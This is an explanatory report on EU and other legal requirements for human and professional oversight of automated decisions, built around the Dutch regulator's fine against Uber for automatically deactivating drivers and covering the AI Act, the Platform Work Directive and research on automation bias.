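# Oversight of automated decisions by qualified professionals and independent bodies

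## What the principle says and what its terms mean

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to decide something about a person or a matter, or to produce the output that in practice settles it. Public authorities and companies use such systems to work out who gets a social benefit, a job interview or a loan, and to help with medical diagnoses. Many of these systems use artificial intelligence, but *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's institutions, also counts programs that apply fixed rules. The usual safeguard is human oversight, in which people monitor the system or examine its outputs and have the power to change or stop them.

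For some automated decisions, lawmakers want the person overseeing them to be a qualified professional, such as a doctor, lawyer or accountant, or someone from outside the organisation. The European Parliament called for both in a single sentence in February 2020, and most of the terms in that sentence are harder to interpret than they look.

### Paragraph 10 of the 2020 resolution

Agence Europe's *Parliament validates its position on artificial intelligence* (2020) reported that the European Parliament adopted a resolution on automated decision-making and consumer protection on 12 February 2020. In paragraph 10, Parliament accepted that automation can make services more efficient and accurate, but insisted that "humans must always be ultimately responsible for, and able to overrule" decisions in professional services, such as medicine, law and accounting, and in banking. It also recalled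 "the importance of supervision or independent oversight by qualified professionals" wherever a decision is automated and legitimate public interests are at stake.

The duty to keep humans responsible is strict ("must always"), but it covers only professional services and banking. The part about qualified professionals applies to any automated decision that affects a legitimate public interest, but in it members only recalled that oversight is important. The text joins supervision and independent oversight with "or", so on a plain reading supervision by a qualified person inside the organisation would be enough.

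The English wording above comes from the draft, De Sutter's *Motion for a Resolution on automated decision-making processes* (2020), which Petra De Sutter tabled for the internal market committee six days before the vote. It survived. Paragraph 10 has the same content in the adopted text in the Official Journal, whose Polish edition is the European Parliament's *Zautomatyzowane procesy podejmowania decyzji* (2020). An English summary of the adopted text, the European Parliament's *Resolution on automated decision-making processes*, repeats the paragraph almost word for word. The one change that drew attention was elsewhere: members struck a reference to data protection legislation from recital D. (The Polish translators rendered "professional services" as services within regulated professions, meaning professions that the law opens only to people with a given qualification. That suits medicine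 and law better than it suits banking.)

The resolution is not binding. *European Parliament shows (again) its stance on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from the digital-rights group Access Now, points out that all such resolutions are non-binding. The EU's binding duties on oversight are in other texts, chiefly the AI Act.

### Which public interests count

Members did not define "legitimate public interests". The best guide is a law they cited twice, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/958* (2018), also known as the Proportionality Test Directive. It requires a member state that restricts who may practise a profession to show that the restriction serves a public interest and goes no further than necessary. Reading paragraph 10 through this directive is an inference, since the directive's drafters had professions in mind, not algorithms. But the directive is closely relevant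 to automated decisions. If a state allowed only licensed physicians to sign off a computer's diagnosis, it would be creating what the directive calls a reserved activity, which is work open only to holders of a particular qualification.

Recital 17 contains the list of interests. Public policy, public security and public health come from the EU treaties. The Court of Justice has recognised the others in its case law:

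- sound finances for social security;
- the protection of workers, consumers and other people who receive services;
- the proper administration of justice;
- fair trade transactions, the fight against fraud and tax evasion, and effective fiscal supervision;
- transport safety;
- the environment, including the urban environment, and the health of animals;
- intellectual property, and the national historic and artistic heritage;
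- social policy and cultural policy objectives.

Purely economic reasons, such as promoting the national economy at the expense of fundamental freedoms, do not count. Purely administrative reasons, such as carrying out controls or gathering statistics, do not count either. On this reasoning, a government could require an accountant's signature on automated tax returns to prevent tax evasion, if the signature really helped, but not just to keep accountants in work.

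The list is not closed. This matters for banking because financial stability is not on it, although Parliament named the banking sector. A state would have to argue from consumer protection or fraud, or show that the court accepts another interest.

To justify a qualification requirement, a state must do more than name an interest from the list. Under recital 21, it may treat the requirement as necessary only where existing measures, such as product safety or consumer protection law, are unsuitable or not genuinely effective. Under recital 24, if the state's only aim is consumer protection and the risk stays between the professional and the client, it must consider a milder measure than reserving the work for qualified professionals. For example, it could protect a professional title or keep a register, and let customers choose. Reserving the work becomes an option where the aim is to prevent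 serious harm to a public interest such as health.

The case for making work a reserved activity, which only qualified professionals may carry out, is much stronger when mistakes harm third parties. If a program makes a mistake when checking company accounts, it can harm lenders and investors who rely on the result even though they didn't hire anyone to produce it. A bad valuation of a used car hurts the buyer, who can get a second valuation and rely on consumer law.

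The milder options depend on people being able to choose, and in this respect automated decisions fit the directive badly. Somebody who wants tax advice can pick a registered adviser over an unregistered one, but somebody turned down by a bank's software picks neither the software nor the person who checks it, and may see only the refusal. The drafters anticipated part of this problem. They start from the gap in knowledge between professionals and clients in recital 20, and accept in recital 26 that technology may narrow or widen it.

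Under recital 22, a measure that has no effect on the stated aim is not suitable, and under recital 13 the state bears the burden of proof. So evidence on whether professional review reduces harm is part of the legal case for requiring it.

### Qualified, and independent of whom

A qualified professional is someone whose training and competence for the decision are certified, usually by a licence, and who answers to a professional body or regulator. A person can be qualified without being independent, such as a company doctor who can recognise a bad medical decision but is paid by the company. An outside auditor may have no ties to the company but lack the training to see that the software's interpretation of a symptom is wrong.

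A licence gives its holder some ability to resist an employer, because the holder can lose it for misconduct and the employer cannot restore it. Recital 28 of the directive suggests that this is not always enough. Where nothing else secures a profession's independence, it lets states limit outside shareholdings in professional firms or reserve the majority of votes for people who practise. Professional bodies also have their own interests. Recital 14 warns that their policy choices may favour established operators over newcomers, and an association of accountants has an obvious stake in whether software may do accounts without accountants.

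An experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, suggests how strongly an employer's interests can influence professionals. As the EDPS describes it, 1,400 professionals made decisions in human resources and lending, some of them with recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which was designed to reduce bias. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness, even when nobody had stated those interests. The experiment did not compare insiders with outsiders, so it doesn't show whether outsiders would have done better, but it casts doubt on the hope that experience in the job is enough to ensure fair decisions.

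Independent reviewers can do little without authority. In 2020 Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. When the Royal Statistical Society offered to help review the algorithm, Ofqual responded with non-disclosure agreements.

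Independence can also mean independence from the machine. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish people who form a judgement alongside a system from people who can no longer form it without the system. Their test is whether the person could in principle have reached the same judgement by other means. They describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that they use its criteria to judge which patients are in danger, even when overriding an alert. An employment contract won't reveal this dependence. An outside auditor can also develop it if they only ever see the system's own outputs.

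### Checking a decision and checking a system

In individual review, a person examines a particular decision, before it takes effect or on appeal. System-level oversight means testing, validating, monitoring or auditing the system as a whole, without examining each decision.

Baum and Laux distinguish two roles for a person who oversees decisions as they happen. The person can be a gate, meaning the system does not act until they approve, or a switch, meaning the system acts by default but they can step in, for example by objecting within thirty seconds. A person in either role is "able to overrule", so paragraph 10 does not make clear which one Parliament wanted.

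Requiring a person to approve every automated decision is often less safe than it looks, because that person may end up clicking "approve" without examining anything, which is called rubber-stamping. Baum and Laux do not count case-by-case approval as oversight at all, and argue that a well-prepared supervisor with the power to stop the system may protect people better. They draw the same contrast between Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which depends on whether a decision rests solely on automated processing, and the AI Act, which requires effective oversight. Their definition is stricter than ordinary usage, in which a doctor who seriously examines each case before signing would surely count as providing oversight, but rubber-stamping is a risk under either definition.

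*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that uses software to look for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects a mistake in one patient's report in real time. Over days or weeks, a clinical safety officer watches for drift, meaning a change in the software's performance over time, and the software's designers may retrain it. A compliance officer checks the whole arrangement against regulations and contracts.

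A radiologist may spot a bleed that the software missed, but cannot tell from one scan that the software misses more bleeds in one group of patients than in another. That pattern appears only across many scans, and finding it comes too late to help a patient who has already gone home. Detecting drift also takes someone who understands statistics and the software, whereas reading a scan takes a radiologist. Baum and Laux see these layers as a partial answer to the company doctor's problem. When one person has to both make the decision and oversee the system, an independent overseer further removed from the decision can supply the missing distance.

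### What an effective reviewer needs

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the purpose of oversight and argue that a person can achieve it only under four conditions.

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work fails this condition, and so does a right to object in an office where nobody acts on objections.
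- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the possible remedies. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control:** the person can decide on a course of action and follow through. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can a job so dull that any normal mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, and gives other interests suitable weight. A racist who oversees university admissions might have power, knowledge and self-control in plenty, and use them to mark down applicants of colour.

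The EDPS calls the third condition agency and shifts its meaning slightly, from the reviewer's state of mind towards the freedom to override without fear of the employer. Polish job centres show why this shift is useful. Between 2014 and 2019 they used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person got. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

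The earlier distinction between qualification and independence matches these conditions fairly well. Sterz and colleagues say that expertise in the field supports causal power and epistemic access, while role conflicts threaten fitting intentions. Their example of a role conflict is a personnel manager who must invite the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. Holding reviewers accountable may make them pay closer attention, but they may let a bad output stand if every override requires a written report.

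Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility. If so, Parliament's demand that humans be "ultimately responsible" is harder to meet than it sounds. An employer can name a responsible person in a contract, but that person is not morally responsible for the outcome if they lack power, knowledge or self-control. Legal responsibility may well differ, as Sterz and colleagues note. The four conditions are a conceptual proposal, not an experimental finding, and they do not specify how much of each is enough.

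Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it, undermines several of the conditions at once. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of it. People overlook problems that the system failed to flag, and they act on wrong advice. One way to measure the second is to record people's judgements before showing them the system's output, then count how often a wrong output leads them to abandon a correct judgement. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from clinical software raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%. The research behind that figure was limited, covering tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and giving drugs. The size of the effect also seems to vary with the task, the interface and the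 reviewer's accountability, so the 26% figure can't be assumed to apply to bank lending.

Accurate systems make the problem worse, because reviewers can reasonably turn their attention elsewhere when a program is nearly always right. After enough uneventful months, this can turn into what psychologists call learned carelessness. Explanations from the system don't reliably prevent it. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. Their accuracy fell significantly when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited, easily readable explanation. Having reviewers reach their own view before they see the output is more promising, although it takes time.

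### When review adds more errors than it removes

People also sometimes overrule a system that was right. Whether review helps overall depends on the balance between the mistakes it corrects and the mistakes it introduces, and that balance can be delicate. In an invented example, a system makes 10,000 decisions and reviewers look at every one. They catch 60% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverse 1% of the correct ones.

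| | If 5% are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 300 | 60 |
| Errors that they miss | 200 | 40 |
| Correct decisions that they reverse | 95 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 295 | 139 |

The same reviewers, working equally well, remove two fifths of the weaker system's errors but increase the better system's errors by more than a third. The better system makes so few errors that the reviewers wrongly reverse more correct decisions than they fix wrong ones.

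Review reduces errors only if the system is wrong often enough. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, c the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they reverse. Review removes ce errors per decision and adds f(1 − e), so it helps when ce is larger than f(1 − e), which rearranges to e > f/(c + f). With c at 0.6 and f at 0.01, the break-even error rate is 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%. If the system's error rate is below that, the organisation would make fewer mistakes without review.

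This calculation assumes that c and f stay fixed, which is doubtful given automation bias. If reviewers grow careless and catch only 20% of errors while still reversing 1% of correct decisions, the break-even rate rises to about 4.8%. Review then barely improves even the system that is wrong 5% of the time, reducing its errors from 500 to 495.

The example also assumes that all errors do equal harm, and for the decisions in paragraph 10 they often don't. Suppose letting a wrong decision stand does ten times as much harm as reversing a correct one. The break-even rate becomes f/(10c + f), about 0.17%, and review is well worth having for a system that is wrong 1% of the time. If mistaken reversals do more harm, the break-even rate rises instead. No formula can determine which error is worse, because that is a question about medicine, credit or justice.

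The example also assumes that each decision has a right answer that somebody could in principle establish, that reversing a wrong decision always produces a correct one, and that the reviewers' time is free. These assumptions favor the reviewers, but the example also assumes that nobody learns from the errors they catch, which works against them. If someone traced half of the 500 errors to a single fault and repaired it, 250 errors would remain, compared with 295 after reviewing all 10,000 decisions, and there would be no mistaken reversals.

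Reviewers don't have to examine every case. Suppose a filter for the system that is wrong 1% of the time picks out 1,000 doubtful cases containing 80 of the 100 errors. At the same rates, reviewers catch 48 of those errors and wrongly reverse about 9 correct decisions. That leaves roughly 61 errors, compared with 139 when they examined every case. A filter that accurate would be hard to achieve. Appeals can also direct reviewers to likely errors when people who received wrong decisions are the most likely to complain, but they miss anyone who never learns that a computer made the decision.

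## Uber's automated suspension of drivers

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber used software to monitor its drivers in Europe and to deactivate their accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Drivers with deactivated accounts couldn't earn money through the app. In August 2026 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly because no human took part in those decisions.

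The public interest at stake is the protection of workers, which the Proportionality Test Directive lists. The directive also lists the fight against fraud, which is the best argument for suspending a suspicious account quickly. The case depended on Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's most general rule on automated decisions about people. Article 22 often requires a human to be involved, but that person doesn't have to be a qualified professional or come from outside the company.

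### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

The software tracked how people drove and how customers rated them. According to a Reuters report on CNA, the behavior it treated as fraud included taking unnecessary detours to inflate a fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Both depend on the driver's intent, which location data may not reveal. For example, a detour around a closed road can follow the same route as one taken to inflate the fare.

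France's data protection authority, the CNIL, worked with its Dutch counterpart on the case. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the Dutch authority objected to temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and to temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings. It considered all of them automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention".

The case began when PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, helped French drivers request data about the algorithmic decisions that affected their work. In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights organisation, filed a collective complaint with the CNIL on behalf of 171 drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation under the GDPR because Uber's European headquarters is in the Netherlands. The complaint had already led to two Dutch fines, one of €10 million in 2023 for failing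 to inform drivers properly and one of €290 million in 2024 for transferring data outside the EU.

The authority ruled on automated deactivations on 17 August 2026 and announced its decision four days later. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber had violated Article 22 by making fully automated decisions about drivers and Article 13 by not telling them enough about this.

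The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, which it put at about €44.5 billion. The GDPR's ceiling of 4% would have allowed a fine of roughly €1.78 billion, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The actual fine is about 1.85% of turnover.

### Uber's reply and its appeal

Uber disputes the decision and calls the fine disproportionate. In a statement in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly $1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), the company said the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago". A spokesperson said Uber ended the temporary fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The authority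 agrees that the violations have stopped. Ending them may help Uber argue for a smaller fine, but it doesn't make the earlier decisions lawful.

Uber and the authority disagree less about what happened in fraud cases than in ratings cases. Uber told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not permanently deactivate those accounts without human review. Both statements are compatible with the authority's finding on fraud, which covers only temporary deactivations. But the authority also says that computers sometimes permanently deactivated drivers with persistently low ratings, while Uber says it has never automated a permanent deactivation. If Uber can show that a person reviewed those ratings cases before the drivers were deactivated, it will have answered the most serious accusation, though not the one about temporary deactivations.

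Uber also says that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated only 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and one of the two grounds, so it leaves out everyone whose account the software suspended for suspected fraud. It is therefore too incomplete to show that the fine, about €6.5 million for each of the 126 drivers, was excessive. The authority hasn't published its own count, so outsiders can't tell whether the practice affected hundreds of people or many thousands.

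Uber has appealed. On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that there was no final judicial decision, and the law firm Mills & Reeve mentioned no ruling when it wrote about the appeal on 4 November. The amount of the fine could well change. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under legal challenge. Uber is also still contesting its fines from 2023 and 2024.

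### The three elements of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Dutch authority enforces this right as a prohibition. This matters a lot for drivers because people can only invoke a right they know about, and Uber hadn't adequately told its drivers that software was making these decisions.

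The first element, a decision, was easy to establish in Uber's case because the software switched the account off. A decision is harder to establish when software only produces a score and someone else acts on it, as with the credit scores that the EU's Court of Justice considered in its SCHUFA judgment.

The second element is that the decision rests solely on automated processing. The passengers' ratings don't make it a human decision, because passengers were judging a trip, not deciding whether the driver should keep working, and may not have known that their rating could have that effect. Even a simple rule that deactivates every account below a certain rating would count as automated processing.

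The third element is a legal or similarly significant effect. Losing an income clearly qualifies, even if the driver has no employment contract, but a ten-minute suspension probably wouldn't. The threshold is somewhere in between, so it matters whether Uber's fraud suspensions really were brief. A driver suspended for a Saturday night may lose a good part of the week's earnings.

If all three elements are present, an organisation may still automate the decision under one of three exceptions:

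- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the organisation;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

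None of the exceptions clearly covers Uber's practice. Consent means little if drivers would lose the work by refusing. The contract exception seems more plausible because Uber has a contract with each driver, but it applies only if automatic deactivation is necessary for that contract. This is hard to argue, since Uber dropped the practice years ago and still runs its platform.

So the timing of human review matters. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) concludes that companies need a human available to step back in when people feel the automation has treated them unfairly. That is good advice for a company with a valid exception, but it is too weak for one without, because a later review cannot make an unlawful decision lawful. Monique Verdier, the Dutch authority's deputy chair, was stricter: "These decisions should have been looked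 at first by a human being."

### The case for suspending first

A reasonable argument against Verdier's rule, at least for fraud, is that a dishonest driver can keep overcharging passengers while the suspicious account waits for a reviewer.

Suppose an honest driver earns €150 a day and a dishonest one overcharges passengers by €50 a day. The software flags 100 drivers, and a reviewer takes a day to reach each file. If 80 of the flags are right, immediately suspending all 100 drivers saves passengers €4,000 and costs the 20 honest drivers €3,000. If only 70 are right, it saves passengers €3,500 and costs the honest drivers €4,500. With these invented figures, automatic suspension saves passengers more than it costs honest drivers only if more than 75% of the flags are right.

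Faster reviews don't change that percentage, but they reduce the harm to both drivers and passengers. If a reviewer reaches each file within an hour, honest drivers suspended before the review lose little work, and passengers face little added risk if Uber waits for the review before suspending anyone. A company with enough reviewers to work this quickly therefore has much less need for automatic suspension.

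The sum also gives equal weight to a euro lost by a driver and a euro lost by a passenger, although the driver may need it for rent and the passengers' losses are spread over many people. Nobody can do the calculation for Uber without knowing how often its flags were wrong, and neither the European Data Protection Board's summary nor the CNIL's notice includes an error rate. Article 22 doesn't require one, because a fully automated suspension is unlawful unless an exception applies, however accurate the software is.

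The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would loosen the rule, turning Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an organisation could also decide by automated means alone even when a human could have made the decision, PPC Land reports. This would weaken the objection that Uber didn't need to automate. Uber would still have had to explain the system to its drivers, which the Dutch authority found it had failed to do.

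### How regulators recognise a rubber stamp

The Uber decision doesn't settle how much human involvement is enough, because the authority found none. Under EU guidelines on the GDPR, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement", and oversight must be more than a token gesture. Hiring someone to click "deactivate" each time the software recommends it would therefore not be enough.

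The most detailed attempt to explain what this means in practice is *Meaningful Human Intervention*, which the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, put out for consultation in March 2025. It lists questions for organisations to ask themselves, grouped under people, technology, process and governance. The authority stresses that the list isn't a checklist and that not every question applies to every decision.

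Many of the questions concern what the reviewer knows. A reviewer who sees only the data that the software used can do little more than repeat its calculation. In one of the authority's examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late, and a human notices that the worker had a dentist's appointment. In another, a delivery company's algorithm uses customer ratings to select complaints for investigation. A person checks whether each complaint is specific and serious, because a vague one may come from a customer who wants to harass the driver. According to the authority, Uber deactivated drivers based on their ratings without this check.

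The authority also expects reviewers to have the knowledge and skills to make the decision themselves, and at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. It asks whether they could decide without the algorithm, which is similar to Baum and Laux's test for independence from the machine. If one person can't master both the subject and the software, the authority suggests using a team.

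People who oversee an automated system also need the authority to overrule it, both on paper and in practice. The consultation document describes a manager who receives an alert about an underperforming employee and immediately sees that the system has linked it to the wrong person, but has never been shown how to correct the error. Fear can also keep staff from making corrections. At the Polish job centres, a trainer who had helped design the profiling tool warned staff not to correct its results, because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

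Time also matters, but the authority refuses to set a minimum number of minutes because a decision with minor consequences may need less. It warns against daily targets and quotes research on content moderators at a large social network, who often got only a few seconds for each post. The researcher concluded that they were employed partly to suggest human agency where there was very little.

The order in which reviewers see information can bias them. If they first see a red "potential fraudster" label, it may influence how they judge everything after it. The authority suggests presenting information neutrally and having reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's output. It also suggests including people the algorithm didn't flag, so that reviewers can't assume everyone they review is suspicious.

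### Why a low override rate proves little

To find out whether the review is real, the authority suggests first measuring how often reviewers change the system's output (the override rate). This takes little effort, but the result is easy to misread.

The invented example in the previous section shows why. Careful reviewers, who caught 60% of the errors and wrongly reversed 1% of correct decisions, would change 159 out of 10,000 decisions by a system that was wrong 1% of the time. Careless reviewers, who caught 20% of the errors, would change 195 out of 10,000 decisions by a system that was wrong 5% of the time. The careless team has the higher override rate, about 2% compared with 1.6%, because its system makes many more mistakes. An inspector who looked only at these rates would wrongly suspect the careful team.

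A better test is what the authority calls mystery shopping. The organisation plants false data or wrong outputs and counts how many its reviewers notice. If it planted 100 errors, the careful team would catch about 60 and the careless team about 20, regardless of how good the system is. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a misplaced comma that turns €100 into €10,000 is much easier to spot than an honest detour that looks like fraud.

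The authority also recommends tracking complaints, but these can miss people who don't know they have a right to human intervention. In research it published in April 2026, nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had this right. Checking reviewers too much can also make them feel watched and less willing to challenge the algorithm.

The final guidance came out in July 2025 and kept the same four groups of questions, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025). The authority left open what counts as a decision and when a decision affects someone significantly, and promised more work on the second question. For a company deciding whether it may suspend an account for two hours, the second question matters most.

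The guidance still allows plenty of automation. In earlier advice on Article 22, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted that software may select cases by risk without specific legislation, if people then intervene meaningfully in assessing the selected cases and someone has examined the risk of discrimination beforehand. That advice concerned public bodies, but the same division of labour would have suited Uber. The software could have flagged the detours, and a person could have decided whether they were fraudulent.

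### No licence, and no independence from the employer

Parliament's 2020 resolution called for supervision or independent oversight by qualified professionals. Article 22 of the GDPR sets a lower requirement, human intervention "on the part of the controller". The controller is the organisation that decides how to use the personal data, in this case Uber, so an Uber employee can intervene. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act call for competent people with the authority to act, but likewise don't generally require them to be licensed or to come from outside the organisation.

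Requiring the people who review suspensions to hold a licence may not have helped Uber's drivers. No profession certifies people to judge whether a detour was honest. That judgment takes some knowledge of local traffic and of how the software treats location data, and a willingness to phone the driver. An employment lawyer might bring more respect for fair procedure, but a state that reserved the work for lawyers would have to show that this reduced wrongful suspensions, and this case provides no evidence of that.

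Independence is the more serious gap, because the reviewer has to settle a dispute between a driver and the company that pays the reviewer's salary. The Dutch authority treats an employer's interest in the outcome as an obstacle to meaningful intervention, and gives the example of an insurance intermediary that instructs its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. But its remedies are mostly internal to the company, such as not training reviewers to favour the company. The Joint Research Centre's experiment gives some reason to doubt that these are enough.

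The independent overseers in this case were the data protection authorities. They could demand evidence and impose a fine, and Uber couldn't dismiss them. But their decision came six years after the complaint, long after Uber had ended the practice. A fine may deter other companies, but it doesn't compensate drivers for income lost in 2019. PersonalData.io is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

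### The Platform Work Directive

Later laws have taken different approaches, and the EU's Platform Work Directive is the closest to the Uber case. It covers people who work through digital labour platforms, whether or not they are employees. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

Article 10 of the directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. It doesn't repeat the exceptions for contracts and consent in Article 22 of the GDPR. The people who oversee the automated systems need competence, training and the authority to override decisions, and the directive protects them from dismissal or other punishment for doing that job. Article 11 also gives workers the right to written reasons and to request a review, and the platform must reply to that request within two weeks.

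Protection from dismissal gives reviewers some independence without moving them out of the company, and it directly addresses the fear that kept Polish advisers from correcting the profiling tool. But a manager who wants fewer overrides can still set tight targets or pass a reviewer over for promotion, and the reviewer would find it hard to prove the motive.

The main objection to the directive is about speed. If a human must decide even on a temporary suspension, platforms need reviewers at night and at weekends, which a small platform may find expensive. Some platforms may respond by using reviewers who approve everything within seconds. The rules on reviewers' competence and authority are meant to prevent this, but someone has to enforce them. The directive also doesn't cover workers outside platform work, so an employee whose warehouse uses similar software still depends on the GDPR and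 national employment law.

### California's duty to corroborate

California's SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027, requires a human to corroborate decisions that rely primarily on an automated system. Article 22, by contrast, covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so an employer can try to avoid it by adding a person to the process. Adding someone who merely clicks "approve" would not avoid SB 947, because the decision would still rely primarily on the software.

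Requiring corroboration is also more concrete than requiring meaningful involvement. If the software flags a detour, a reviewer could look for a passenger's complaint or a similar pattern on other trips. An inspector can later ask to see what the reviewer found, which is easier than establishing how carefully the reviewer considered the case.

The word "primarily" will cause arguments, however. An employer may claim that the software's score was one factor among several, and it is hard to measure how much weight a manager gave it. In addition, people who have to corroborate a suspicion look for evidence that supports it, and may find some even when the suspicion is wrong, because a driver with thousands of trips will have a few odd ones. The duty would work better if reviewers also had to record any evidence in the driver's favour.

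### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK has loosened its rules, which resembled the EU's before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Mills & Reeve explain that a company may now make automated decisions on the basis of its legitimate interests, without needing a contract, a legal obligation or consent. It must provide safeguards, including telling people about the decisions and giving them a way to contest them and obtain a human review. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data, such as health information.

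The argument for this approach is that human reviewers spend their time on decisions that people think are wrong. It also reduces the mistaken reversals and carelessness that come with reviewing every output of a very accurate system. A reviewer who handles only contested cases sees more real mistakes and hears the affected person's side.

But the burden shifts to the suspended driver, who has to notice the decision, understand that a computer made it, know about the right to a review, and then go without income until somebody replies. The Dutch survey suggests that many people would not know about this right, although British figures might differ. Some of those who do know will find it easier to sign up with another app than to argue.

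Mills & Reeve caution that Uber's process wouldn't necessarily have been legal in the UK. That would have depended heavily on the safeguards. If Uber had told drivers about the software and offered them a prompt human review, British law might have allowed it to suspend them before the review took place. For a driver suspected of fraud, the difference between the two systems would then be whether the account stays active during the review.

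## How EU law has written the principle into binding duties

Article 22 of the GDPR can require a human to take part in a decision, but it doesn't specify what that person must know or be able to do. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 regulation on the sale and use of AI systems, is more specific. A company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and an organisation that uses one must appoint people capable of overseeing it. Unlike Parliament's 2020 resolution, these duties are binding, although most don't apply until December 2027. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, covers a narrower set of decisions but comes closer to the independent oversight that Parliament described.

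### Which systems count as high-risk

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, which by its definition infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that some automated decision-making systems fall outside that definition. If a programmer writes a rule that deactivates every driver with a rating below 4.5, the software probably infers nothing, so the AI Act's oversight duties probably wouldn't apply, though Article 22 of the GDPR still could.

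An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess under existing EU safety law, as with many medical devices. It can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* lists the annex's eight areas as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice.

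The provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market, decides whether its product is high-risk. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale, supervise that decision. Providers therefore have a reason to describe a hiring tool as something less risky. Under the European Commission's draft, excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service isn't enough to avoid the high-risk classification if the provider's marketing promotes those uses. An employer who turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants may also take on the provider's duties.

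### The public interests on the list and the professions left out

The AI Act protects health, safety and fundamental rights. Recital 5 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, calls these public interests. Many of the uses listed in Annex III also match a public interest named in the Proportionality Test Directive. The rules on hiring tools protect workers, those on credit scoring and insurance pricing protect consumers, and those on courts protect the administration of justice.

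The list matches the fields that Parliament named in 2020 much less well:

- **Medicine:** diagnostic software is high-risk mainly when it is a medical device that needs outside assessment. Annex III itself covers little medical work beyond emergency triage.
- **Law:** the annex covers tools that help judges research and apply the law, but not software that a law firm uses to advise a client.
- **Banking:** it covers the scoring of people's creditworthiness, but not fraud detection or trading.
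- **Accounting:** it isn't on the list, and neither is tax advice.

A likely reason is that the drafters were looking for decisions about individuals. A rejected job applicant can point to a right that the employer may have violated, whereas a mistake in a company's accounts costs lenders and investors money. This focus on individuals leaves out some of the third parties for whom the case for oversight by a qualified professional is strongest.

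Outside the high-risk category, the Act's only general duty on staff competence concerns AI literacy, and the Omnibus weakened that duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support it, without guaranteeing any particular level. An accounting firm's real constraints therefore come from the rules of the profession.

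### When the system only helps with a decision

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they don't materially influence the decision. The system must do at least one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications;
- improve work that a person has already completed, such as the wording of a report;
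- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless somebody properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

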